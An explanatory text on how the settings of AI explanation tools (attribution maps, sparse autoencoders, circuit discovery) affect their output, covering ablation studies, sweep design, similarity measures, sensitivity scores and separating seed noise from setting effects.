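# Choosing the settings of explanation tools: ablation studies, sensitivity reporting and tests of usefulness

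## Explanation tools and the settings that shape their output

An explanation tool is a method that takes a trained AI model, usually with some inputs, and returns an account of what drives the model's behaviour. People need such tools because engineers choose a neural network's data and training procedure but don't write its behaviour themselves. Training sets millions or billions of numerical parameters, and their combined effect is very hard to read directly.

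Explanation tools have their own settings, or hyperparameters, which the analyst picks before running the tool. Some settings hardly matter and others change the result a good deal. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to spot damaged barley grains and explained the decisions with methods including LIME. LIME cuts an image into segments and gives each segment one score for its influence on the output. For the same grain and network, two ways of cutting up the image produced two different explanations.

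A granularity parameter is a setting that fixes how coarse or fine the units of an explanation are, or how many of them it uses. The setting for how finely to cut the image is one example. Sensitivity is how much an explanation, or its score, changes when a setting changes but the model and input stay the same. Someone who sees only one of the two barley maps cannot judge its sensitivity.

### Three families of tools

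An attribution map gives each part of a single input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. In an image, the parts may be pixels, square patches or superpixels (irregular segments of similar neighbouring pixels). Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Others hide part of the input and record what happens. Occlusion, for instance, slides a blank window across the image. Attribution works much the same way for text. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) score the parts of the context a language model uses when it answers. A part can be anything from a whole document to a single word, though their experiments mostly use sentences. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that such maps show which parts of the input matter but not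 what the model does with them.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on the inside of the model. When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers, and a single number in that list rarely stands for one recognisable thing. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A big collection of activations $h$ goes in. Out come the dictionary $D$ and, for every activation, a list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, such that $h \approx Dz$. In the standard version, training minimises

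$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction and the right-hand term pushes most coefficients to zero, more strongly for a larger $\lambda$. Each dictionary entry is a latent. Analysts read the passages on which a latent is most active and try to guess the concept it stands for, if it stands for one. The granularity parameters are the dictionary size (the number of latents) and L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Take an activation of 2,000 numbers and a dictionary eight times as large: the SAE has 16,000 latents, and perhaps 32 of them describe any given token. Barez and colleagues report dictionaries of 2 to 16 times the length of the activation and, for a variant that fixes the number of active latents outright, common values from 32 to 150.

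A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. To find one, the analyst supplies the model, a set of prompts that call for the behaviour, and a measure of success. One much-studied set has prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the small language model GPT-2 completes with "John". The tool treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its edges are the flows of information between components. Barez and colleagues describe a procedure named ACDC, in which the tool goes through the edges one at a time, replaces the signal on each with the signal from an altered prompt, and measures how much performance changes. The tool removes each edge whose effect falls below a threshold, and the remaining edges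 make up the circuit.

| Tool | Granularity parameter | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Size of patch, superpixel or text unit | Many small parts, each with its own score | Few large parts; no detail within a part |
| SAE | Dictionary size | Fewer, broader latents | More, narrower latents |
| SAE | L0 | Short description of each token, more left out | Fuller description, longer to read |
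| Circuit | Edge threshold | Large graph with many weak edges | Small graph that may lose part of the behaviour |
| Circuit | Choice of unit (a category, not a number) | Coarse: keeping a node keeps all its connections | Fine: each edge stays or goes separately |

The direction differs from row to row. A small patch makes an attribution map finer, while a small dictionary makes an SAE coarser.

### Two meanings of "ablation"

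Researchers usually examine a setting through an ablation study. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) trace the technical use of the term "ablation" to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who proposed removing parts of a complex system and observing how performance changes. In deep learning, the term now covers almost any experiment that varies part of a method, including its hyperparameters.

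*Tokengeist* (2026), a paper on tracing which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output, includes a small ablation study that compares three attribution methods using either sentences or words as the units. Sentences worked better for two of them. One of the two averages the model's attention weights, which tend to concentrate on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and averaging over a whole sentence reduces the effect of those tokens. Words worked better for the third method, AttnTrace, and on one benchmark they raised the share of true sources that its recursive version found by 0.28. Running a tool at several values of a setting and comparing the outputs is called a sweep, and most evidence on sensitivity comes from sweeps.

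A component ablation disables or replaces part of a trained model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests what the region does. Hütten and colleagues did this to three object-detection models by setting 5% to 50% of the weights in a chosen part to zero. In the oldest of the three, zeroing half of the weights in the encoder's attention layers lowered a measure of how well the model places its boxes around objects by 39 percentage points. Doing the same to the decoder's self-attention had almost no effect.

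The experimenter also has to choose a value to replace the removed component's output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives zero and the component's average value over the training data as the usual choices. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead search for the constant that hurts the model least. They argue that a badly chosen replacement can feed misleading information to the rest of the model as well as delete information, so the measured damage mixes the two effects. On the Mary-and-John prompts, most of the measured damage came from the misleading information. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% of the damage that zero did and 33% of the damage that the average did.

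An ablation study of a circuit tool may well vary how the tool ablates components, and a paper that uses "ablation" for both the study and the tool's operation is hard to follow. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use "context ablation" to mean deleting sentences from the input, for which "removal" is a plainer word.

### Granularity and approximation

Many tools use sampling to estimate scores that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. ContextCite drops random subsets of sentences from the document, records how likely the model still is to produce its original answer, and fits a linear model whose weights become the sentence scores. The number of subsets is an approximation setting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried 32, 64, 128 and 256. With 32 subsets, the scores matched or beat those of rival methods, and more subsets could improve them further. The scores should converge as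 the number of subsets grows, so a difference between the scores from 32 subsets and those from 256 is error, and the remedy is to use more subsets.

The choice between scoring sentences and scoring paragraphs changes what is measured. The two kinds of score describe the effects of different removals, so no amount of sampling turns one into the other. Dictionary size also changes what is described, so it is not an approximation setting that brings the analyst closer to one true list of concepts as it grows. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent that responds to "bank" in a small SAE can split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. Which list is better depends on what the analyst wants to know.

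The two kinds of setting interact, since finer units are more numerous and need more samples. AttnTrace became so slow with words as units that *Tokengeist* uses sentences for every method. Some settings belong to neither kind. The colour that replaces a hidden patch, like the value that replaces a knocked-out component, defines what "absent" means. Taking more samples does not settle that choice, and the choice does not change the size of the units.

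### A worked example

Suppose a language model is given a museum's annual report, twelve sentences in three paragraphs, and asked how many people visited last year. The figure, 48,000, appears twice in the second paragraph, as the year's total in sentence A and as a record number of visitors in sentence B. With the full report, the model answers "48,000" with probability 0.90. Removing either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.90, because the other is enough, but removing both lowers it to 0.05, because the model then has to guess.

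The simplest way to score the parts is leave-one-out attribution, which *AttriBoT* (2024) defines as the fall in the log-probability of the response when one source disappears:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Here $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question, $C$ the whole context and $s_i$ the source that the analyst removes.

| Removed | Probability of "48,000" | Score |
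|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sentence B | 0.90 | 0 |
| Any other single sentence | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second paragraph | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| First or third paragraph | 0.90 | 0 |

The sentence-level explanation gives all twelve sentences a score of zero. The paragraph-level explanation gives the second paragraph a score of 2.89 (log 0.90 − log 0.05) and every other paragraph zero. Both are correct, because the second paragraph is necessary for the answer but no single sentence is. The twelve zeros therefore don't prove that the model ignored the report.

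A simplified version of ContextCite keeps sentences as the units but uses a different method. A coin toss decides whether each sentence stays, and A's score is the average fall in log-probability when A is out. B is also out in about half of those cases, which gives a fall of 2.89, so A's score tends towards 2.89 / 2, or about 1.45. B's score tends towards the same value. A short run can give a different result. For example, if A is out three times and B is out with it only once, A scores 2.89 / 3, or about 0.96. More tosses will correct this sampling error, but the score will still tend towards 1.45 rather than 0 or 2.89.

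Working from coarse to fine does not always help either. *CafGa* (2025) describes a method that scores large units such as paragraphs first and then splits only the highest-scoring one. With leave-one-out scores, that method would find the right paragraph here but nothing within it after the split.

Real documents repeat themselves like this fairly often. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that for 19.5% of the long-document questions in their main test sample, an exact copy of a needed fact appeared outside the location that the benchmark marks as the evidence. They then covered up evidence in documents with copies and asked the questions again. Of the answers that had been correct, 41% to 56%, depending on the model, stayed correct when only the marked location was covered but became wrong when every known copy was covered. The samples were small, with 25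 to 32 questions for each of four models, and every input contained a copy by design, so the percentages measure the strength of the effect in documents that repeat themselves. ContextCite, run on the same inputs, split the credit roughly as the coin-toss arithmetic predicts. The marked passage received about a third of the score that an unrepeated passage gets, and all the copies together received about as much as one unrepeated passage.

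Switching to paragraphs would not have fixed the leave-one-out test in most of these cases, because 56 of the 59 repeated facts had a copy on a different page. The unit has to contain every copy, and sometimes no part of the document does. *Cited but Unused* (2026) points out that a model may also be able to produce a fact from memory. In identifying which source drove a claim, leave-one-out scored 0.541 and ContextCite 0.507 for one model, where 0.5 is chance. Removal also has a limit that applies to any unit. If two passages state the same fact, Yuan and colleagues note, covering either or both cannot reveal which one the model read.

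### Stability, faithfulness and usefulness

The museum example makes it hard to treat disagreement between settings as a defect, or agreement as a merit. An explanation is stable if it stays the same under changes that should not matter, but researchers differ on which changes those are. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness in terms of changes to the input, especially tiny ones. Barez and colleagues include changes of random seed, paraphrases of the input and small changes to hyperparameters. It isn't obvious that moving from sentences to paragraphs should make no difference to an explanation.

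A tool can also be stable without being useful. One that always returned the same map would be perfectly stable and worthless, and some real tools have come close to this. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, recount a check in which researchers randomised part of a model's parameters, wiping out some of what it had learned, and then reran several gradient-based methods. A few of the methods produced the same explanations as before. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains duplicates or paraphrases, attention-based scores can look stable because they spread importance over all the repeated material. Yet in such prompts, removing the top-ranked pieces hurt the answer less than removing the bottom-ranked ones.

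Those methods lack faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computes. How convincing people find an explanation is a poor guide to its faithfulness. A network may recognise diseased barley by patterns that no grain expert would use, and Tětková and colleagues warn that people may then reject a correct explanation as nonsense. Tests of faithfulness therefore tend to change something and measure the effect. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the probability of the original answer drops.

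Usefulness is how much an explanation improves performance on a stated task, compared with having no explanation or using a simpler method. Barez and colleagues propose measuring it directly as how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. If people are right 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% of the time with one, the explanation scores 15 percentage points. A full printout of the model's parameters would be entirely faithful to the model but would score close to zero.

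Whether an explanation is useful depends as much on the task as on the explanation itself. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who will act on a list of suggested changes and needs every item to work, with a scientist looking for new leads, who can tolerate false alarms and a much longer list. In the museum report, someone checking where the figure of 48,000 came from needs the paragraph scores. An editor deciding whether to cut sentence A gets the right answer from the sentence scores, provided that sentence B stays.

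## Running a sweep and measuring how far the explanation moves

A sweep keeps the model and the input the same and changes the tool. The analyst can then compare the explanations themselves or their scores on some test. DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists both approaches in its catalogue of metrics for explanations. The two can give different results, so it is worth doing both. A "sensitivity" result in a paper may come from neither, because in the work that Subhash and colleagues review, the word means how far an explanation moves when the input changes.

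### Setting up the runs

The analyst starts by listing every choice made in getting from the trained model to the explanation. According to *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a circuit depends on how finely the graph divides the model, what replaces a removed signal, how the analyst measures success on the task, how the tool estimates each edge's importance, the threshold and the search procedure. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices, including the random seed and the form of the prompts, using GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John prompts.

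Each setting then needs a few levels that a competent analyst could defend. Mahale used only levels that appear in a published implementation, which guards against the objection that the values were picked to make the tool look bad. In *SAM*, a study of attribution maps for image classifiers, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) built their sweeps around published defaults. For example, they tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. They compared the map from the default 50 copies with those from 100, 200, 500 and 800.

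Dictionary sizes should usually increase by a constant factor. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs, includes a series of dictionaries that double in size from about 16,000 latents to about 524,000. Six evenly spaced sizes over the same range would jump from 16,000 to about 118,000, and the remaining four steps would be much smaller in proportion.

Some combinations of settings are redundant. Two of Mahale's seven ways of replacing a signal never use the altered prompt, so varying it would only have produced duplicate runs. Runs can also crash. One of the seven methods for scoring edges failed on all 220 of its runs, and Mahale reported the failure without changing the code. Dropping such runs without saying so, or repairing them after seeing the other results, would change what the sweep covers.

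The analyst keeps everything not on the list fixed and repeats the whole set of runs over several seeds and many inputs. It helps to write down what the seed controls. In LIME it determines which random sets of segments the tool hides, in an SAE it sets the starting weights of the dictionary, and in Mahale's study it selects the prompts. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, starting weights and hyperparameters all shift benchmark results markedly. They also found that randomising more of these sources at once brought an approximate estimate closer to the ideal one, with a fifty-first of the computation. Each repeat should therefore change the seed and the sample of inputs together, unless the analyst wants to separate the effects of the sources.

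Variation between inputs isn't always noise, though. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found circuits for individual prompts in a task where GPT-2 must make a verb agree with its subject. The prompts came from several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. An average over all the templates would describe neither group well, so Wu and colleagues keep the templates apart when they compare circuits from different samples of prompts.

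### One setting at a time, or every combination

The sweep with the fewest runs starts from the default and changes one setting at a time. With five settings at four levels each, this takes 16 runs, one for the default and three for each setting's alternatives. Testing every combination would take 4⁵, or 1,024. Changing one setting at a time also makes the results easy to interpret, because any change in the explanation must come from the setting that was changed.

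The trouble is that settings can interact. Suppose a tool like LIME hides segments of a photograph either by painting them grey or by filling each one with its own average colour. A faithfulness test scores the resulting maps from 0 to 1, with these invented results:

| | Grey fill | Average-colour fill |
|---|---|---|
| 50 segments | 0.70 (default) | 0.71 |
| 200 segments | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Changing only the number of segments lowers the value by 0.02, and changing only the fill raises it by 0.01. An analyst who moved one setting at a time would predict 0.69 for the bottom-right cell and conclude that neither setting matters. The true value is 0.35. The difference, −0.34, is the interaction, and only a run in that cell can reveal it. A plausible cause is that a small segment filled with its average colour looks much as it did before, so the tool hides almost nothing, whereas a large segment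 loses its detail.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) show in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that varying one setting at a time explores little of the possible range when there are many settings. If three settings are the sides of a cube with the default at its centre, a one-at-a-time sweep reaches the middles of the faces but never the corners. Every point it tests lies within the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills about half of the volume. With ten settings, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25%. About a third of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed across the sciences varied one factor at a time. This works when the effects simply add up, but a one-at-a-time sweep cannot establish that they do.

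Mahale's grid contains a large, real interaction between replacement method and altered prompt. The interaction accounted for 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), against 4.4% for the replacement method alone. A sweep of altered prompts under one default replacement method would have measured their effect for that method only. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) changed six SAE settings one at a time around a baseline and found comparable results. This is decent evidence about settings near the baseline, but little evidence about combined changes, such as a large dictionary with a weak sparsity penalty.

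The analyst can also choose an intermediate design, such as a full grid over the two or three settings most likely to interact, or 50 combinations drawn at random from the 1,024. Saltelli and colleagues count random draws as a proper global method because all the settings vary at the same time.

### When one setting moves something else

A sweep over one setting can change two quantities at once. In an SAE, the number of active latents depends on both the penalty $\lambda$ and the dictionary size. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) trained 256 SAEs on a forecasting model, with four penalties and two dictionary sizes. At every penalty, the larger dictionary had a higher L0. An analyst who enlarges the dictionary while holding $\lambda$ constant therefore gets more active latents per token as well as more latents to choose from, and cannot tell which of the two changed the explanation.

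One remedy is to hold the number of active latents (L0) fixed and let the penalty vary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches a target L0, with five seeds for each target. Another remedy is to rerun part of the sweep with the confound removed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measured how many latents of a small dictionary persist in larger ones, in a sweep where the number of active latents also varied. For a dictionary of 512 latents, 59% persisted with 32 active, but 43% persisted when it was replaced by a version with 128 active. For 4,096 latents, the figure fell from 73% to 59%. Many latents still persisted, but the percentages also depend on sparsity.

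Holding L0 fixed while varying dictionary size can also bias the comparison. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) built a toy problem with known true features, of which 11 are active on average. For an SAE with 25 latents, fewer than the number of true features, the best L0 was about 7.6. If the best L0 depends on dictionary size, a single value will suit some dictionaries better than others. Probably the only full solution is to sweep a small grid over both.

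Cut-offs cause a similar problem. If an analyst keeps the ten highest-scoring segments of a photograph, they cover 20% of the picture when it is divided into 50 equal segments and 5% when it is divided into 200, so the explanation looks more focused at the finer setting whatever the model does. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) kept the top 100 SAE latents in each layer of a language model. They accounted for 75% to 85% of the total attribution in most layers, but only about 30% in the earliest layer. Keeping a fixed share of the area, or of the total score, makes explanations at different settings easier to compare.

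Some papers study the cut-off itself. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) scored how well the separate effects of selected latents add up to their joint effect. The score rose from 0.26 with 6 latents to 0.79 with 20, with dips in between. The paper presents this as how the score changes with the size of the explanation. The values for larger explanations are not better estimates of the values for smaller ones.

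### Measures of similarity

After the runs, the analyst needs to measure how much two explanations differ. The choice of measure depends on whether the explanation is a ranking, a picture, a set of parts or a dictionary.

Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the same $n$ parts. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of part $i$, and there are no ties, then

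$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose one setting ranks five segments 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The measure weights a swap at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top, which is a drawback when people will only look at the top few.

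The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares small windows of two pictures $x$ and $y$ and averages the results:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and we ignore them below. Take a window of four pixels with scores (0, 0, 1, 1). Halving the scores to (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) gives a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although the ranking hasn't changed. If the bright pair instead moves one pixel left, to (0, 1, 1, 0), the similarity is 0, even though the old and new positions share a pixel.

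How high an SSIM counts as "the same" is debatable. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) sets the threshold at 0.99, based on research into when people see two images as alike. A low value is also hard to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated noise minimises the expected size of SSIM, so a method with grainy maps will seem very sensitive for that reason alone. Smoothing raises SSIM. Bansal and colleagues compared maps from two classifiers, one trained to resist tiny changes to the image. With plain gradients, the average SSIM between the two was 0.239. When they explained the ordinary classifier with a method that produces cleaner-looking maps, the average rose to 0.377. They also used Spearman correlation and a comparison of edge patterns, and a sweep of attribution maps should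 probably do the same.

Jaccard overlap suits explanations that select parts, such as the edges of a circuit or the top ten segments. It is the number of parts in both selections divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two selections of ten that share five have 15 different parts between them, so $J = 5/15 = 0.33$. Whether that is a lot depends on how many parts there were to choose from. Let both selections contain $k$ of $E$ parts, chosen at random. Any given member of $A$ is also in $B$ with probability $k/E$, so the expected number of shared parts is $k^2/E$. The union then has about $2k - k^2/E$ parts, and the ratio is

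$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/E}{2k - k^2/E} = \frac{k}{2E-k}$$

For ten segments out of 50, the overlap expected by chance is 10/90, or 0.11, so an overlap of 0.33 is well above chance. For 40 out of 50, chance is 40/60, or 0.67, so an overlap of 0.67 is no better than random selection, even though it looks high. For 200 of the 32,491 edges in Mahale's graph of GPT-2, chance is only 0.0031. When the graph is large, circuits can easily beat chance and still have little in common. The average overlap that Mahale observed was only 0.14, although that is about 45 times the chance level.

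The formula is an approximation because it divides one average by another. With two parts out of four it gives 0.33, where the exact average is 0.39. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio and notes that it works well for large sets. For small ones, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) works from the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of shared parts. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) applies it to circuits of unequal size. The analyst can also build the correction into the measure. Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes, is

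$$KI = \frac{oE - k^2}{k(E-k)}$$

where $o$ is the number of shared parts. It equals 1 for identical selections and 0 at chance. The two selections of ten from 50 score (250 − 100)/400, or 0.375. Two selections of 40 from 50 that share 32 parts score exactly 0.

Unequal sizes also limit how high Jaccard overlap can be. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 28 edges scores 10/28, or 0.36. If a setting changes the size of the selection, part of any fall in overlap comes from size alone, so it is best to compare selections of equal size wherever the tool allows.

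SAE dictionaries need a matching step first, because latents have no fixed order: number 17 in one dictionary has nothing to do with number 17 in another. Each latent has a direction $d$, and the cosine similarity of two directions is

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|}$$

The analyst can pair each latent in one dictionary with the most similar latent in the other, even if several share a partner, or can require one-to-one pairs with the greatest total similarity (Hungarian matching). Suppose one dictionary has directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the other has (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). Both latents in the first dictionary are closest to (0.96, 0.28), with similarities of 0.96 and 0.94, so the mean is 0.95. One-to-one matching pairs the second latent with (0, 1) instead, at a similarity of 0.60, and the mean drops to 0.78. With a common cut-off of 0.7, the first method matches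 100% of the latents and one-to-one matching matches 50%.

In practice the rules may differ much less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found nearly identical sets of matched latents under both, with an overlap of 0.978. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter criterion and counts a latent as shared only if the directions that read from the model's activation and the directions that write the reconstruction give the same pairing, with both similarities above 0.7. A chance level helps here too, and *PhysSAE* (2026) measures it by matching two random dictionaries of the same size. Random directions in a long activation are nearly at right angles, so if activations have 768 numbers, the best of 32,768 random partners reaches a cosine of only about 0.15.

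Two latents with a high cosine similarity may still have different effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also counting how many matched pairs have matching effects when removed.

### A single score for sensitivity

Barez and colleagues propose a score that summarises a whole sweep. Run the tool at every configuration $\omega$ in a set $\Omega$, compute some metric for each, and take

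$$\text{HP-Sensitivity} = \frac{\max_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{Metric}(\omega) - \min_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{Metric}(\omega)}{\text{mean}_{\omega \in \Omega}\, \text{Metric}(\omega)}$$

A lower value means a more robust finding. The score is simple and has no units, which makes it tempting to compare across papers.

This can be tested on a real grid of settings. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) trained nine SAEs on a model of patient records, one for each combination of dictionary size (1,536, 3,072 or 6,144 latents) and number of active latents (8, 16 or 32). For each SAE, it reports the share of the activations' variance explained and the AUC for predicting death from the latents (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The scores below are calculated from those figures.

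| Metric | Configurations | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | All nine | 0.669 | 0.941 | 0.818 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained | Six, without 8 active latents | 0.842 | 0.941 | 0.892 | 0.11 |
| Variance unexplained | All nine | 0.059 | 0.331 | 0.182 | 1.50 |
| AUC for predicting death | All nine | 0.916 | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.03 |

Dropping one level cuts the score to a third, so the score depends heavily on the range the analyst chose. Bansal and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the size of an occluding patch. A sweep from 5 to 53 pixels moved the accuracy scores more than a sweep from 52 to 54 did. The score is also 0.33 for one of variance explained and variance unexplained and 1.50 for the other, even though the two add up to 1 and so contain the same information. The difference between highest and lowest is 0.272 both times,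 but the mean changes. Comparing this score across metrics is therefore close to meaningless, and even for a single metric it matters whether the analyst writes it as x or 1 − x.

The score also tends to grow as the sweep gets more thorough, because an extra level can widen the gap between highest and lowest but never narrow it. If a setting has no effect and the metric merely fluctuates around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected score is about 0.03 for two runs and about 0.08 for ten. Testing more levels therefore tends to make the tool look worse. The standard deviation across levels does not have this bias, and it should be reported with the score and the list of levels. Another option is to skip the division. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports the plain range over a setting, averaged over layers, and compares it with the differences between layers, which are the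 paper's main subject.

These repairs don't help if the explanation changes while the metric stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran seven configurations of a circuit tool on a small Llama model, for a task in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. In six of them, the circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs. The circuits from those six differed widely, even though their sensitivity score of 0.05 looks excellent. One matched the study's reference circuit exactly, while the overlap of the other five with it ranged from 0.57 down to 0.09. The lowest value came from a circuit of 10 edges that shared only 3 with the reference circuit's 28. The metric can also change while the explanation stays nearly the same. When Bansal and colleagues changed the patch size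 by one pixel, the maps stayed almost identical, with an SSIM close to 1, but the score for locating the object varied by about 10% of its mean.

### Explanations in different units

All of these comparisons require the explanations to divide the input into corresponding parts. A map with 50 segments and one with 200 have no common list of parts to rank, nor do scores for sentences and scores for paragraphs.

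One solution is to convert both to a common unit. Two image maps can both become maps of pixels, and a set of edges can become the set of components those edges touch. Scores for small parts can be added up to give scores for larger ones. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) does this for groups of genes, which makes sense because the individual scores add up to the total effect and the groups cover everything without overlapping. Many tools produce scores that don't add up this way. In the museum example, the leave-one-out scores of the sentences add up to 0, while the paragraph containing them scores 2.89. The coin-toss scores do add up, because sentences A and B get 2.89/2 each. A mismatch after conversion can therefore come from the method's arithmetic, so the analyst should know in advance whether its scores are meant to add up.

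Converting from fine to coarse also discards the detail within each large part. When SAEs differ in size, one-to-one matching leaves the larger one's surplus latents unmatched. It is more informative to match each latent to its nearest one in the other dictionary and report the share of latents in each dictionary that have a close match.

The other solution is to compare what people would conclude from the explanations. Mahale wrote a fixed rule that turns each circuit into a short statement, for instance that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and involves many components. Two circuits agree if they lead to the same statement, whatever their units. Such a rule is used to calculate the flip rate, the probability that two specifications lead to different conclusions. Mahale published the rule as code and didn't use a language model for it, because that would have added variation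 of its own. The results now depend on how the statements are worded, since a vague statement will stay the same under nearly any change of setting.

### Seeds against settings

If a tool gives a different explanation with a new seed, some of the movement in a sweep has nothing to do with the setting. A small variance decomposition separates the two. Here are invented faithfulness scores for three numbers of segments and three seeds:

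| Segments | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Within each row the variance is 0.0004, and that is seed noise. The variance of the three means is 0.0025. A little of this is also seed noise, because averaging over three seeds leaves a third of it (0.00013), so the settings themselves contribute about 0.0024. Their share of the total is the intraclass correlation:

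$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} = \frac{0.00237}{0.00237+0.0004} \approx 0.86$$

If the seeds scattered five times as widely around the same three means, the seed variance would be 0.01. A third of that is more than 0.0025, so the estimated effect of the setting would be zero. A sweep with one seed per level cannot distinguish these two cases.

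The second situation is a real risk. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained four variants of an SAE with three seeds each and scored them at nine points during training. Differences between variants accounted for only 9% and 10% of the variance in two standard benchmark scores, and most of the rest was noise between seeds and between training checkpoints. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which applies the ICC to AI agents, warns that a few failed runs can inflate the seed variance disproportionately because the calculation squares deviations. The paper reports the result with and without those runs, and a sweep in which some trainings collapse should be reported the same way.

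Averaging a score over many images before comparing settings can hide the effect of the random seed. Bansal and colleagues found that varying the number of superpixels in LIME moved one accuracy score 130.5 times as much as varying the seed did. They had first averaged the score over 1,735 images, which cancels most of the random variation between one image and the next. They also found that the map for a single image can change visibly with the seed, which matters to a doctor looking at the map for one scan.

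For explanations that have no score, the analyst can compare average similarities instead. Barez and colleagues define cross-seed agreement as the mean similarity over all pairs of seeds. The analyst computes this at a fixed setting, then computes the mean similarity between runs at different settings. If two seeds at the same setting overlap by 0.60 and two settings overlap by 0.58, changing the setting has had almost no effect beyond that of changing the seed. If the second figure is 0.25, the setting has had a large effect. The analyst needs to measure cross-seed agreement again at each level of the setting, because it can depend on the setting. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that it falls as the dictionary grows.

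Méloux and colleagues did the most thorough analysis of this kind for circuits. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like a poll result, and trace its variation back through the pipeline. They first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2, one input at a time. Even then, an edge's effect varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Selecting only the top edges means this variation can change which edges are in the circuit. When they resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times (a bootstrap) and ran the whole tool each time, the circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average across three models and three tasks.

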